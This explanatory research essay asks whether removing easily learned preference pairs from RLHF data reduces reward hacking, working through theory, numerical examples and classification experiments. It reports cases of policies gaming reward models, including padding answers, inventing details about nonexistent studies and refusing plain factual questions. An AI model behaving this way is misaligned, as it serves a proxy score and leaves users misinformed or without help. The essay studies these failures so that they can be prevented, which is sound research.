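# Does removing easily learned preference pairs reduce reward hacking in reinforcement learning from human feedback?

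## How preference training works and what the proposal claims

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of which of two answers is better. Researchers first used it on simulated robots and Atari games, then on models that summarise text, and developers now use it to turn general text predictors into assistants that follow instructions. Its best-known weakness is reward hacking, in which the model's score improves more than its answers do. One proposed remedy is to remove from the training data the comparisons that a model learns most easily, on the theory that they teach shortcuts such as "longer is better". Whether that could work depends on the details of the training procedure, because "easy" refers to a quantity within that procedure.

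### The training pipeline

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, set out the three-step method that most later work follows. They used it at OpenAI, with 40 contractors, to turn the language model GPT-3 into an assistant called InstructGPT. In step one, the team trained GPT-3 to imitate good answers that the contractors had written for about 13,000 prompts. In step two, the contractors ranked the model's answers to about 33,000 prompts. Each ranking yields preference pairs, which consist of a prompt and two answers, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. The team trained a second network, the reward model, on these pairs to score any answer with a single number. In step three, the language model, now called the policy, answered about 31,000 prompts that had no human labels. The reward model scored the answers,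 and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the policy to produce more answers like those that scored well.

Human judgement therefore reaches the policy only through the reward model. If the reward model has learned the wrong preferences, step three trains the policy on them. Developers accept this indirect method because people find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, especially when the goal is something like tone or safety (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

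The link between comparisons and scores is a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Take the score of the chosen answer minus the score of the rejected one, and call it the reward margin, m. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that a person prefers the chosen answer is

σ(m) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m))

and training adjusts the reward model to make the loss, −log σ(m), as small as possible on average over all pairs. When the two answers get equal scores, m = 0, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.693. At m = 3 the probability is 0.953 and the loss only 0.049. If the reward model ranks the pair the wrong way round, with m = −2, the loss is 2.13. An easy pair is one with a low loss. Since the loss falls steadily as m grows, a low loss and a large positive margin are the same thing, provided that the same model supplies both at the same moment in training.

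A pair's effect on the margin m depends on the slope of the loss, which has size 1 − σ(m). This is 0.5 at m = 0 and 0.047 at m = 3. An easy pair therefore has most of its effect early in training, and by the time its margin reaches 3, that effect is about a tenth as strong as at the start.

Step three has a safeguard. Instead of the reward alone, the policy maximises

average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model)

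where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities over answers have moved from those of the model that came out of step one, and β sets the price of moving. In practice developers subtract a charge from the reward of each sampled answer. With β = 0.1, an answer that the policy has made twenty times more likely than it was at the start loses 0.1 × log 20, or about 0.3 points. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the charge: it keeps the policy close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it preserves some variety in the answers.

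The same paper introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. The objective above has a known best solution, in which the probability of an answer equals its probability under the starting model times e^(reward/β), up to a factor that depends only on the prompt. Solving for the reward gives β × log(policy probability / starting probability), plus a term for the prompt that cancels when one answer's reward is subtracted from the other's. The policy's probabilities therefore give an implicit reward margin, which DPO uses as m in the same loss, −log σ(m). Much of the evidence on easy and hard pairs comes from DPO, where "easy" means easy for the policy, since it is the only model being trained.

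### Reward hacking and the over-optimisation curve

Reward hacking is behaviour that raises the measured reward without serving the aim the reward stands for. For example, a policy might pad every answer because padding scores well. Under a stricter, formal definition by Skalse and colleagues, cited in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), hacking occurs only when optimising the imperfect reward lowers the expected true reward. Harmless padding is therefore hacking only under the broader definition.

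Researchers measure over-optimisation, the pattern in which the training reward keeps rising while true quality levels off or falls. Lambert's *Over Optimization*, a chapter of an online textbook, distinguishes this from over-fitting, in which a model keeps improving on its training examples but not on new ones. An over-optimised policy may also score highly on new prompts, because the score itself is an imperfect measure of quality. The chapter reproduces an early demonstration by Bai and colleagues, who split a preference dataset in half, trained one reward model on each half, and optimised a policy against the first. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on the first reward model stopped carrying over to the second.

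The classic measurement comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels cost too much for the number of runs they wanted, so they used the score from a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold reward, the trusted measure of quality. They labelled 100,000 pairs with this model, trained smaller "proxy" reward models on those labels, and optimised policies against the proxies with no KL penalty while tracking both scores. The proxy reward kept climbing, while the gold reward rose to a peak and then fell. They fitted the gold reward as a function of d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The fit was d(a − b log d) for reinforcement learning and d(a − b d) for best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The best-of-n curve is a parabola in d that peaks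 at d = a/(2b).

Several of their other results are relevant to deleting data. More preference pairs gave a higher gold reward and less over-optimisation, and below about 2,000 pairs the proxies hardly beat chance. Four passes over the same pairs made no difference, whereas one pass over four times as many pairs helped substantially. A KL penalty worked like early stopping, halting the policy at some point on the curve without changing the curve itself. They also showed that well-behaved random error in the proxy, independent of true quality, could only slow the rise of the gold reward. For the gold reward to fall, either the noise must be less well-behaved or the proxy must be systematically wrong, and shortcuts are an obvious candidate for such systematic error.

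That work used GPT-3 models and is now four years old. Later experiments provide stronger evidence for the gap between the two rewards than for the fall. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found the same rise and fall in DPO and two related methods. The runs with the loosest constraint peaked after only a quarter of one pass through the data. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) replaced the reward model with a language model that graded answers against lists of criteria. On medical questions, a stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%.

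In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) kept a KL penalty in place, and the gold reward levelled off instead. Even so, between 41% and 66% of the gain in training reward was not matched by a gain in gold reward. According to *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), repeating the whole cycle with fresh comparisons reduces over-optimisation but does not eliminate it, and the improvement starts to level off after three rounds.

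So the fall is common but not inevitable, and its shape depends on what is wrong with the reward model. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a limiting case in which a proxy overrates every answer by the same constant. This does no harm because the proxy still ranks the answers correctly. Errors do harm when they are tied to a feature that the policy can produce more of.

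Wang, Du and colleagues trained two reward models on pairs from one pool, matched them for accuracy on held-out pairs, and found that neither model's scores reflected whether an answer was true. One rewarded confident specifics, and policies trained against it invented details about nonexistent studies, laws and towns in 97% to 100% of probes. The other rewarded the appearance of diligence, and policies trained against it declined to answer 67% to 98% of plain factual questions, typically explaining how to look the answer up. Neither model's scores reflected whether an answer merely went along with a user's mistake, but that behaviour did not increase because neither model gave it extra reward. Since both models were trained on pairs from the same pool, the pairs alone probably do not determine which bad habit a reward model rewards; the underlying language model matters too.

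### The proposal in five premises

A core feature, such as correctness, makes an answer good, while a shortcut feature, such as length or formatting, only predicts the label in the training data. Deng and Yang (2024) coined the phrase "data-induced reward hacking" for cases where a shortcut in the preference data later leads to reward hacking. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) treats wordiness, an agreeable tone and sycophancy as instances of this problem. *One Bias After Another* reports that biases towards length, sycophancy and overconfidence persist across five good current reward models.

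Collecting more of the same data may not cure it. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* proves, for a simplified class of policies, that more data from the same source leaves the dependence on shortcut features in place. That makes it natural to change the mix of the data instead, and deletion is the cheapest change available. The argument for deleting easy pairs needs five premises:

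1. Models learn shortcut features faster than core features.
2. The pairs a model learns fastest are therefore the ones in which a shortcut gives the answer away.
3. A reward model trained without those pairs relies less on the shortcuts.
4. A policy trained against that reward model hacks its reward less.
5. The gain outweighs the loss of coverage, meaning how well the remaining pairs represent the prompts, answers and preferences that the reward model will have to judge.

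Any of these claims can fail while the others hold. A core feature may also be quick to learn, in which case the easy pairs include some that teach it and some that teach shortcuts. Length may still predict the label in the remaining pairs. A reward model that no longer relies on one shortcut may rely on another. For example, when Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues added a length correction to DPO, the policy still over-optimised.

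Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) found in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* that the best attainable gold reward grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If that relationship holds, halving a set of 300,000 comparisons would reduce the gain by only about 3%. But they varied dataset size by adding or removing whole prompts in an order unrelated to reward, so deleting one particular kind of pair could reduce the gain by more or less than that.

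Each kind of available evidence covers only part of this chain. Learning theory and classification experiments address how fast models learn shortcuts and whether removing easy examples weakens those shortcuts, but they involve no policy or reward. Inspecting preference datasets can establish whether the low-loss pairs are the ones that contain a shortcut. Experiments that train on easy or hard pairs and compare win rates measure the net effect on quality, so they cannot separate the benefit of removing pairs from the loss of coverage. Finding out whether a policy hacks less requires training it and tracking a gold reward alongside the training reward.

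Some developers already avoid easy pairs, for other reasons. *R.I.P* (2025) describes a filter that drops prompts where the reward gap is large or the rejected answer is poor, on the grounds that both are signs of a bad prompt. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) trained its reward model on 82,000 pairs. It used a stronger language model to write some of the bad answers and a weaker one to write the good answers, because the answers in each pair would otherwise have been too easy to tell apart.

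### Four measures of "easy"

Low loss early in training matches the theory most closely, because the theory's first premise is about speed. In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) define a pair's "learned step" as the first step of DPO training after which its implicit reward margin stays above 0.4 (a loss below about 0.51). They computed it on held-out pairs and found that models learned the pairs in much the same order across runs.

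Recording the learned step requires testing the model after every update, so they also ranked the held-out pairs by their loss at the end of training, which takes less computation. The two rankings correlated at about 0.93 in each of four models. The rankings may not agree as closely on pairs the model has trained on, because a low final loss on those pairs may only mean that the model has memorised the label.

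Other researchers take the margin from a different model. Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues, in *Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?*, assume access to an ideal reward model and call a pair easy if that model scores the two responses far apart. *Less is More* (2025) reports only a weak correlation between implicit margins and those of an outside reward model. Some pairs with a high implicit margin had a strongly negative outside margin, meaning that the outside model scored the rejected response well above the chosen one. Implicit margins from two Llama models of different sizes, by contrast, agreed closely. *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (2025) notes that advice to keep pairs with large outside margins can therefore conflict with advice to keep pairs with small implicit margins when both are applied to the same pair. The measures sometimes agree,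 however. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026), pairs with larger score gaps also had lower training loss.

The last measure applies to prompts and counts a prompt as easy if the answers to it already score high. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a method that picks low-scoring prompts for step three, after its developers noticed that hacking was more frequent and more severe where scores were high. This method differs considerably from the proposal. Choosing prompts for step three does not change the reward model, and an easy prompt can still produce a hard pair, because two excellent answers can have a margin near zero. Comparing raw scores across prompts is also unreliable, because the Bradley-Terry loss constrains only differences between answers to the same prompt.

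All four measure how easy a pair is, but not why it is easy. Suppose a user asks how to keep basil alive indoors. Both answers recommend a sunny window and moderate watering, but one is two sentences long and the other is four paragraphs, and the labeller chose the longer one. Now suppose a user asks how long to boil a soft egg, and one answer says six minutes while the other, equally short, says sixty. A reward model may well give both pairs a margin of 3 and a loss of 0.049, the first because the chosen answer is longer and the second because the rejected answer is plainly wrong. A rule that deletes pairs with low loss would then remove both.

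Real pairs can be easy for both reasons at once. Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many language models, in which a user asks who the president of South Africa is. The rejected answer is just "Jacob Zuma", which is out of date. The chosen answer names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds a reminder to check recent sources, making it thirty-three words long instead of two. A reward model could reach a large margin by using factual accuracy, length or both, and the loss would be the same.

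## What the mathematics of learning predicts

When a reward depends on only two features, such as accuracy and length, simple algebra shows how much each contributes to the margin. Let the reward of an answer be

w_c × (core feature) + w_s × (shortcut feature)

with both weights starting at zero. For a preference pair, let Δ_c and Δ_s be the chosen answer's value on each feature minus the rejected answer's, so that the reward margin is m = w_c Δ_c + w_s Δ_s. Real reward models are not so far from this. Developers often build one by adding a linear scoring layer to a language model's internal representation of the answer. If that representation stays fixed, fitting the layer is logistic regression on feature differences, as Liu and colleagues point out. In practice training changes the representation too, so the linear results are a guide to what a large network does and not a proof.

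### The first gradient step

The case for deleting easy pairs starts with how training begins. Gradient descent repeatedly moves the weights a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss. With step size η, a single pair moves them by

η × σ(−m) × (Δ_c, Δ_s)

where σ(−m) = 1 − σ(m) is the slope of the loss from the previous section. At the start every margin is zero, so σ(−m) is 1/2 for every pair. After one step on the whole dataset, w_c is therefore η/2 times the average of Δ_c, and w_s is η/2 times the average of Δ_s.

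Suppose the core feature differs by an amount b_c in every pair and favours the chosen answer in a fraction q of them. The shortcut differs by b_s and favours the chosen answer in a fraction α. The averages are then b_c(2q − 1) and b_s(2α − 1), where 2α − 1 is the share of pairs in which the shortcut agrees with the label minus the share in which it disagrees. A feature's contribution to the margin is its weight times its size, so size counts twice, once in learning the weight and once in using it. After the first step, the shortcut contributes more than the core feature if

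b_s²(2α − 1) > b_c²(2q − 1)

A less reliable feature can therefore be learned faster if it is larger in the model's representation. If the core feature is right in 90% of pairs and the shortcut in 80%, the shortcut is learned faster when b_s is more than about 15% larger than b_c. A language model probably represents length more strongly than factual accuracy, but this does not follow from the algebra.

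Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, proved a similar result for neural networks that sort examples into two classes. Their α is the fraction of examples in the majority group, where the shortcut agrees with the label. β^c and β^s are the strengths of the core and shortcut features, and correspond to b_c² and b_s² above. They assume that the core feature always agrees with the label, so q = 1. At the start of training, the core feature's contribution to the network's output grows at speed β^c/2 and the shortcut's at β^s(2α − 1)/2. The shortcut is faster exactly when

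β^s(2α − 1) > β^c

At α = 0.9 the shortcut must be more than 1.25 times as strong as the core feature, and at α = 0.6 more than five times.

Their Theorem 1 shows that if this condition holds, there is an initial period in which every majority example has an expected loss below log 2 (about 0.693) and every minority example has an expected loss above log 2. During that period, ranking examples by this loss perfectly separates those where the shortcut works from those where it fails. This is the best theoretical support for the proposal's first two premises, that models learn shortcuts faster and that the pairs they learn fastest are the ones a shortcut gets right.

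The proof assumes that the network is so wide that it learns like a linear model with fixed features, and that separate parts of the network process the core feature and the shortcut. It does not establish how long the initial period lasts. As a check, Fazla and Hashemi trained an ordinary image classifier on photographs of birds against land or water backgrounds. The part of its output that came from the background settled much sooner than the part that came from the bird.

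An extension of the theorem is less favourable to deletion. It gives each example k its own strengths, β_k^c and β_k^s. The margin of a majority example then starts to grow at a speed proportional to

S_c β_k^c + S_s β_k^s

where S_c and S_s are totals over the whole dataset. The examples learned fastest are strong in both features. In preference data, a pair whose chosen answer is both longer and far more accurate would have a lower loss than one whose chosen answer is merely longer, and a rule that deletes the lowest losses would remove it first.

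Fazla and Hashemi conclude that a single loss score cannot show how hard the core feature is, and they do not recommend deleting examples by loss. They train two networks to score the core feature and the shortcut separately. When they remove some of the examples that contain the shortcut, they usually keep the ones whose core feature is easiest.

### Why easy pairs lose their influence

The factor σ(−m) also supports an argument against the proposal, because easy pairs soon have little effect on the weights. *Deep Learning on a Data Diet* (Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite, 2021) proved a general bound: removing one example from a training step changes the rate at which the loss on any other example falls by at most a constant times the size of the removed example's gradient. The paper used this bound to justify deleting easy images, since the trained model would be much the same without them.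 But if deleting easy examples changes the model little, it cannot do much to remove a shortcut either. However, the bound covers only one step at a time, and at the first step the model has not yet learned any pair, so σ(−m) is not yet small for the pairs that will prove easy.

In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved a stronger result about long training. It applies to linear models on separable data, which for preference pairs means that some set of weights ranks every pair correctly. Gradient descent on the logistic loss then makes the weights grow without limit, while their direction approaches that of the maximum-margin solution, which is the weights with the smallest norm that give every pair a margin of at least 1.

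The slope of the loss shrinks exponentially as the margin grows. If one pair has a margin of 5 and another a margin of 10, their slopes are 0.0067 and 0.000045, so the pair with the smaller margin affects the weights about 150 times as strongly. Eventually only the pairs with the smallest margins still move the weights. These pairs alone determine the final direction of the weights, so deleting any of the others leaves that direction unchanged.

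Take 1,000 pairs in which annotators always choose the better answer, which is also the longer one in 800 pairs and the shorter one in 200. Let both features differ by 1 in every pair. After the first step w_c is 0.5η and w_s is 0.3η, so the 800 pairs have margins of 0.8η and the other 200 only 0.2η. As training continues, w_c keeps growing, roughly as the logarithm of the number of steps. But w_s levels off where the two groups pull on it equally:

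800 × e^(−(w_c + w_s)) = 200 × e^(−(w_c − w_s))

This gives w_s = ½ ln 4, or 0.69. With long enough training, the shortcut becomes negligible next to the core feature even if no pairs are deleted, because the 200 pairs in which length misleads have the steeper slopes.

Deleting half of the 800 pairs makes w_s settle at a lower value, ½ ln 2 (about 0.35), but doesn't change the final direction. Deleting all 800 does change it, because the better answer in every remaining pair is then the shorter one, and the maximum-margin solution rewards brevity as much as quality.

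How much this counts against the proposal depends on how long training lasts. Soudry and colleagues showed that the distance to the maximum-margin direction usually shrinks only as 1/log t, where t is the number of steps. Halving the distance therefore means squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million. A reward model trained for one or a few passes over its data stops long before it gets close to that direction, while the shortcut still has a noticeable share of the margin. Partial deletion can reduce that share. The theorem is also about plain gradient descent, whereas adaptive methods such as Adam, which developers normally use for language models, can lead to a different solution.

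### Which pairs are most informative

Statisticians describe how much a pair can reveal about the weights by its Fisher information. For a linear reward under the Bradley-Terry model, Liu and colleagues give it as

p(1 − p) Δφ Δφᵀ

Here p = σ(m) is the probability that an annotator prefers the first answer, and Δφ is the list of feature differences, (Δ_c, Δ_s). Multiplying Δφ by its transpose gives a small table of the products Δ_c², Δ_s² and Δ_c Δ_s. A pair provides almost no information if its answers are nearly identical, because Δφ is close to zero, or if it is very easy, because the label is almost certain in advance and p(1 − p) is therefore close to zero.

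The most informative pairs lie between these extremes, but they are still fairly easy. With a single feature of fixed weight, the information is proportional to m²p(1 − p). This quantity is 0.06 at m = 0.5 and 0.20 at m = 1, peaks at 0.44 near m = 2.4, and falls to 0.09 at m = 6. At the peak, annotators choose the better answer 92% of the time. The loss on those choices is only 0.09, so a rule that deletes low-loss pairs could easily delete them.

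With two features, the kind of pair matters as well. When the better answer is longer, the label depends on w_c + w_s, and when it is shorter, on w_c − w_s. Neither kind alone can separate quality from length, however many pairs there are. A margin near zero may mean that the two answers are alike, or that one is much better and the other much longer. Pairs of the second sort are the valuable ones for correcting a length bias, and the margin does not identify them. (Pairs that annotators explicitly mark as ties are another matter, since a tie between a long answer and a short one is direct evidence that length should not count.)

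Fisher information can guide which pairs to send to annotators before the labels are known, whereas loss depends on the label. The same two answers have a high loss if annotators choose the worse one, but make an easy pair if they choose the better one. Deleting pairs by loss therefore changes how often the remaining labels agree.

### What happens when loss decides which pairs to delete

Now suppose that the annotators themselves lean towards longer answers. In 800 of 1,000 pairs the better answer is also the longer one, and they choose it 760 times. In the other 200 the better answer is shorter, and they choose it only 120 times. Each feature again differs by 1. Because there are two weights and two kinds of comparison, the reward model can match both sets of odds exactly:

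w_c + w_s = ln(760/40) = ln 19

w_c − w_s = ln(120/80) = ln 1.5

The solution is w_c = 1.67 and w_s = 1.27. The fitted model gives the four groups of pairs these margins and losses:

| Chosen answer | Pairs | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better and longer | 760 | 2.94 | 0.05 |
| Better but shorter | 120 | 0.41 | 0.51 |
| Worse but longer | 80 | −0.41 | 0.92 |
| Worse and shorter | 40 | −2.94 | 3.00 |

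The 760 pairs in the first row are the easy ones. Deleting some of them and fitting the model again gives:

| Easy pairs deleted | Easy pairs left | w_c | w_s | w_s / w_c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 760 | 1.67 | 1.27 | 0.76 |
| 50% | 380 | 1.33 | 0.92 | 0.69 |
| 90% | 76 | 0.52 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| 95% | 38 | 0.18 | −0.23 | −1.29 |

Deleting half of the easy pairs reduces the weight on length by about a quarter and the weight on quality by a fifth, so their ratio barely changes. A policy trained against this reward model would probably hack it less, but mainly because the whole reward is weaker. Shrinking every reward by the same factor has the same effect as raising β, the weight on the KL penalty, and in Gao, Schulman and Hilton's experiments raising β worked only like early stopping. Comparing policies after the same number of training steps could therefore make a weaker reward look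 like a better one.

The length bias disappears when 700 of the 760 easy pairs have been deleted, but by then w_c has fallen to 0.41, about a quarter of its original value. Deleting more pairs reverses the bias, and at 95% deletion the reward model favours shorter answers more strongly than it favours better ones. The losses don't show where to stop deleting, and finding the right point would require knowing which answers are better.

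These changes are consistent with the argument that easy pairs have no influence, because that argument assumed separable data and here the labels conflict. In the original fit, each of the 760 easy pairs has a slope of only 0.05, for a total of 38. They balance the 40 pairs in which annotators chose the worse, shorter answer, which have a slope of 0.95 each and also total 38. Once most of the easy pairs are removed, those 40 pairs lower the weights on both quality and length, because the chosen answer in each is both worse and shorter.

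Deleting half of the 800 pairs at random would leave about 380 on one side and 20 on the other. The odds would still be 19 to 1, so both weights would stay the same. The effect in the table comes entirely from choosing which pairs to delete by their label.

Fithian and Hastie (2013) show in *Local case-control sampling* that if the chance of keeping an example depends on its label, the log-odds a model learns from the remaining data shift by the logarithm of the ratio between the two labels' chances of being kept. They analysed a scheme that keeps each example with a probability equal to the scoring model's error on it, which for a preference pair is σ(−m). The shift is then the scoring model's own log-odds with the sign reversed, so a model fitted to the remaining data learns only what the scoring model missed.

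With the fitted model as scorer, this scheme keeps on average 38 of the 760 pairs, 48 of the 120, 48 of the 80 and 38 of the 40. The kept pairs split evenly in every comparison, so a model fitted to them has both weights at zero. Fithian and Hastie wanted to save computation without changing the answer, so they then add the scoring model's weights back. Here that restores 1.67 and 1.27 from only 172 of the 1,000 pairs. If the model has the right form and the scorer is accurate and comes from separate data, the estimates have only twice the variance of estimates from the full dataset. Someone who wants to remove a length bias has to skip adding the weights back, and so also loses whatever else the scoring model had learned.

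Deletion therefore works best when the scoring model has learned only the shortcut. Annotators chose the longer answer in 840 of the 1,000 pairs, so a model that sees only length would give it a weight of ln(840/160), or 1.66. Using that model to decide which pairs to keep leaves the quality weight, w_c, at its full 1.67, which is much better than the results in the table. But it moves the length weight, w_s, too far, to 1.27 − 1.66 = −0.39, because the length-only model attributed the effect of quality to length in the many pairs where the better answer was also longer.

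This is an argument for scoring pairs early in training, when the model may have learned little besides the shortcut. But early scoring can also introduce a bias that the labels don't contain. Suppose the annotators had no preference for length and chose the better answer 80% of the time in both kinds of pair. A model trained to convergence on all the data gives length a weight w_s of exactly zero and quality a weight of 1.39. After the first gradient step, though, w_s is positive, because the longer answer won 680 of the 1,000 comparisons. The 640 pairs whose chosen answer is both better and longer have the lowest loss at that point. Deleting half of them and training to convergence gives w_s = −0.35, a bias towards brevity.

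Selecting on the label can also mislead when the model is too simple for the data. Fithian and Hastie give an invented example in which eating oatmeal raises the risk of a disease for people with a family history of it and lowers the risk for everyone else. If a model has only one coefficient for oatmeal, that coefficient is 1.4 when the model is fitted to the full population but −0.83 when it is fitted to a sample with equal numbers of sick and healthy people. The standard correction for such sampling does not fix this. A reward model that gives length one overall weight would have the same problem if detail improves answers to some prompts and worsens answers to others. Deleting pairs would then change which prompts most influence that weight.

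### When theory favours keeping hard examples

Two theories of data pruning address more directly whether to keep easy or hard examples. *Beyond neural scaling laws* (Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues, 2022) analysed the perceptron, a simple linear classifier. A "teacher" labels random Gaussian inputs without error, and a "student" learns from the labels. A second student, trained only briefly, measures how hard each example is by its margin. Keeping the hardest examples gave a lower error than keeping a random subset of the same size when examples were plentiful relative to the number of parameters, but keeping the easiest was better when examples were scarce. Easy examples show the student roughly where the boundary between the classes lies, and hard ones then help to place it precisely.

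It is unclear which of these situations preference data resemble. A set of 100,000 pairs is large relative to a scoring layer with 4,096 inputs, the number Liu and colleagues list for a Llama model with 7 billion parameters, but small relative to the whole network. The result also comes from a comparison with a random subset, so a developer can use it to choose which examples to delete but not to decide whether to delete any.

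In the theory, the benefit of pruning also depends heavily on how accurate the scoring model is. If its boundary is 10 degrees away from the teacher's, then with abundant data, keeping fewer than 24% of the examples brings no further gain. At 20 degrees, the limit is 46%. For Gaussian inputs, a model that is off by 10 degrees misclassifies only one example in 18, so the most aggressive pruning doesn't help even when the scoring model is fairly accurate.

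Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat (2025), in *Why Less is More (Sometimes)*, also allowed the labels to be wrong. Their model has a true direction, a direction that the labeller follows, and a direction that a "pruning oracle" uses to judge difficulty. Inputs are again Gaussian, and the learner is a linear classifier trained with squared loss and a penalty on large weights. They proved that when a fixed fraction of a very large dataset is kept, the hardest examples are the best ones to keep if both the labeller and the oracle are nearly perfect, but the easiest are best if the oracle is nearly perfect and the labeller is flawed. Easy examples are probably better with a flawed labeller because it makes most of its mistakes near the boundary, so wrong labels are more common among the hard examples.

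They also compared keeping only the hardest examples with keeping everything, for small and large datasets and for good and poor labels. Keeping only the hardest examples lowered the error only when data were abundant and the labels accurate. In a test on photographs, the better rule changed from keeping easy images to keeping hard ones as the model that supplied the labels improved.

Both theories measure average accuracy on new examples from the same source as the training data, and a model that relies on a shortcut can still do well on those examples. Neither theory includes a policy that searches for answers the reward model overrates. Dohmatob and colleagues leave non-linear models and the feedback loops of RLHF to future work.

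Even so, their second result is a problem for the proposal. Annotators who lean towards length are flawed labellers. In the 1,000-pair example, the weights fitted to their choices point 37 degrees away from quality alone. The theorem then supports keeping the pairs that are easy for a judge who knows which answer is better, such as the one about boiling an egg, where length plays no part. The proposal instead measures difficulty with a model trained on the same biased labels, a case that neither half of the theorem covers. Dohmatob and colleagues also analysed a rule that takes the label into account, but it discards examples whose labels disagree with the oracle. If the oracle is a trained reward model, those are the pairs it ranks opposite to their labels. They have high losses, so the proposal would keep them.

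## Classification experiments on easy examples and shortcuts

The proposal's second premise is that the examples a model learns fastest are the ones it can get right with a shortcut, and its third is that training without them weakens the shortcut. Both are easiest to test in classification, where researchers can plant a shortcut or use a dataset that records which examples contain one. They can check whether the easy examples contain the shortcut, remove some of them, retrain, and test the new model on examples where the shortcut points to the wrong class. Tests on preference pairs are rarely this clean, because nobody knows for certain why an annotator chose an answer.

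Waterbirds is a standard dataset for this purpose. The task is to tell landbirds from waterbirds, but most landbirds appear against land and most waterbirds against water, so the background is a shortcut. Only 1.2% of the training images show waterbirds on land. An ordinarily trained network can classify 97.3% of birds correctly on average but only 72.6% of waterbirds on land. The 72.6% is its worst-group accuracy, meaning its accuracy on the combination of class and background that it classifies least accurately.

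### Methods that reweight easy examples

Those two figures come from Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, which used early learning to find the examples that a shortcut gets wrong. They trained one network for a limited time and collected the training examples it misclassified. They then trained a second network on the whole dataset, with those examples repeated many times. Worst-group accuracy rose from 72.6% to 86.7% on Waterbirds, and from 47.2% to 81.1% on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which hair colour is correlated with gender. In MultiNLI, a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and negation words are a shortcut to "contradicts". Worst-group accuracy rose less on this dataset, from 67.9% to 72.6%.

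The first network's mistakes also test the second premise. On Waterbirds, landbirds on land had a share of the mistakes only 0.02 times their share of the training data, while for waterbirds on land the ratio was 16. The easy examples were therefore overwhelmingly those where the background gave the right answer. The pattern was weaker in MultiNLI. The ratio was 0.19 for contradictions containing a negation word, but only 2.2 for neutral sentences containing a negation word, the group with the lowest accuracy.

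Some examples were hard even though the shortcut gave the right label. Waterbirds on water appeared among the mistakes at 2.4 times their share of the training images, probably because waterbirds of any kind make up only 23% of those images. When the team stopped repeating the images of waterbirds on water, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.7%.

The method also depends on knowing what the shortcut is. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues chose the length of the first training run and the number of repeats by checking worst-group accuracy on validation images with known backgrounds. When they chose these settings by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy was 62.5% on Waterbirds and 40.6% on CelebA, lower than with ordinary training. However, they needed only 119 labelled images on Waterbirds.

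Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, looked for the shortcut even earlier. They proved a result similar to the theorem by Fazla and Hashemi: if a shortcut is strong and common enough, the network's outputs soon separate examples where the shortcut works from those where it fails. Their method groups the examples in each class by the network's output, usually after one or two passes through the data, then samples more often from the smaller groups. It raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 62.6% to 91.6%.

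The proof uses squared loss and treats the network as nearly linear, as *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) points out. That paper proves that SGD prioritizes a shortcut in one model, but it calls the general assumption that networks learn shortcuts faster "tenuous".

Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues also tested UrbanCars, a dataset in which two shortcuts, the background and an object near the car, hint at whether the car is urban or country. When *Just Train Twice* collected its mistakes after one pass, accuracy dropped by 8 points on cars with an unusual background and by 13 points on cars with an unusual object. When it collected them after two passes, the background drop grew to 23 points while the object drop shrank to 5. Their own method reduced the drops to 5 and 3 points, respectively. A similar trade-off between shortcuts could occur in preference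 data, where length, formatting and flattery may all predict the label.

Both methods reduce the influence of easy examples relative to hard ones without deleting any, so the network can still learn from all of them. *Just Train Twice* also compares its method with one closer to deletion, which uses only the fraction of examples with the highest loss at each training step. On Waterbirds, the highest-loss method worked best with the hardest 20% of examples, but its worst-group accuracy was 75.9%, only 3 points above ordinary training. On MultiNLI, it made almost no difference. The hardest examples kept changing during training, and on Waterbirds only 1% to 10% of them were waterbirds on land, compared with 19% of the fixed set of mistakes.

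### Experiments that delete the easiest examples

*Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2020) reports the best early result for deletion. Its filter trains many simple classifiers on random parts of a dataset and tests each on the rest. It removes the examples that the classifiers most often get right, then repeats this on what is left. The filter reduced SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs similar to MultiNLI, from 550,000 examples to 182,000.

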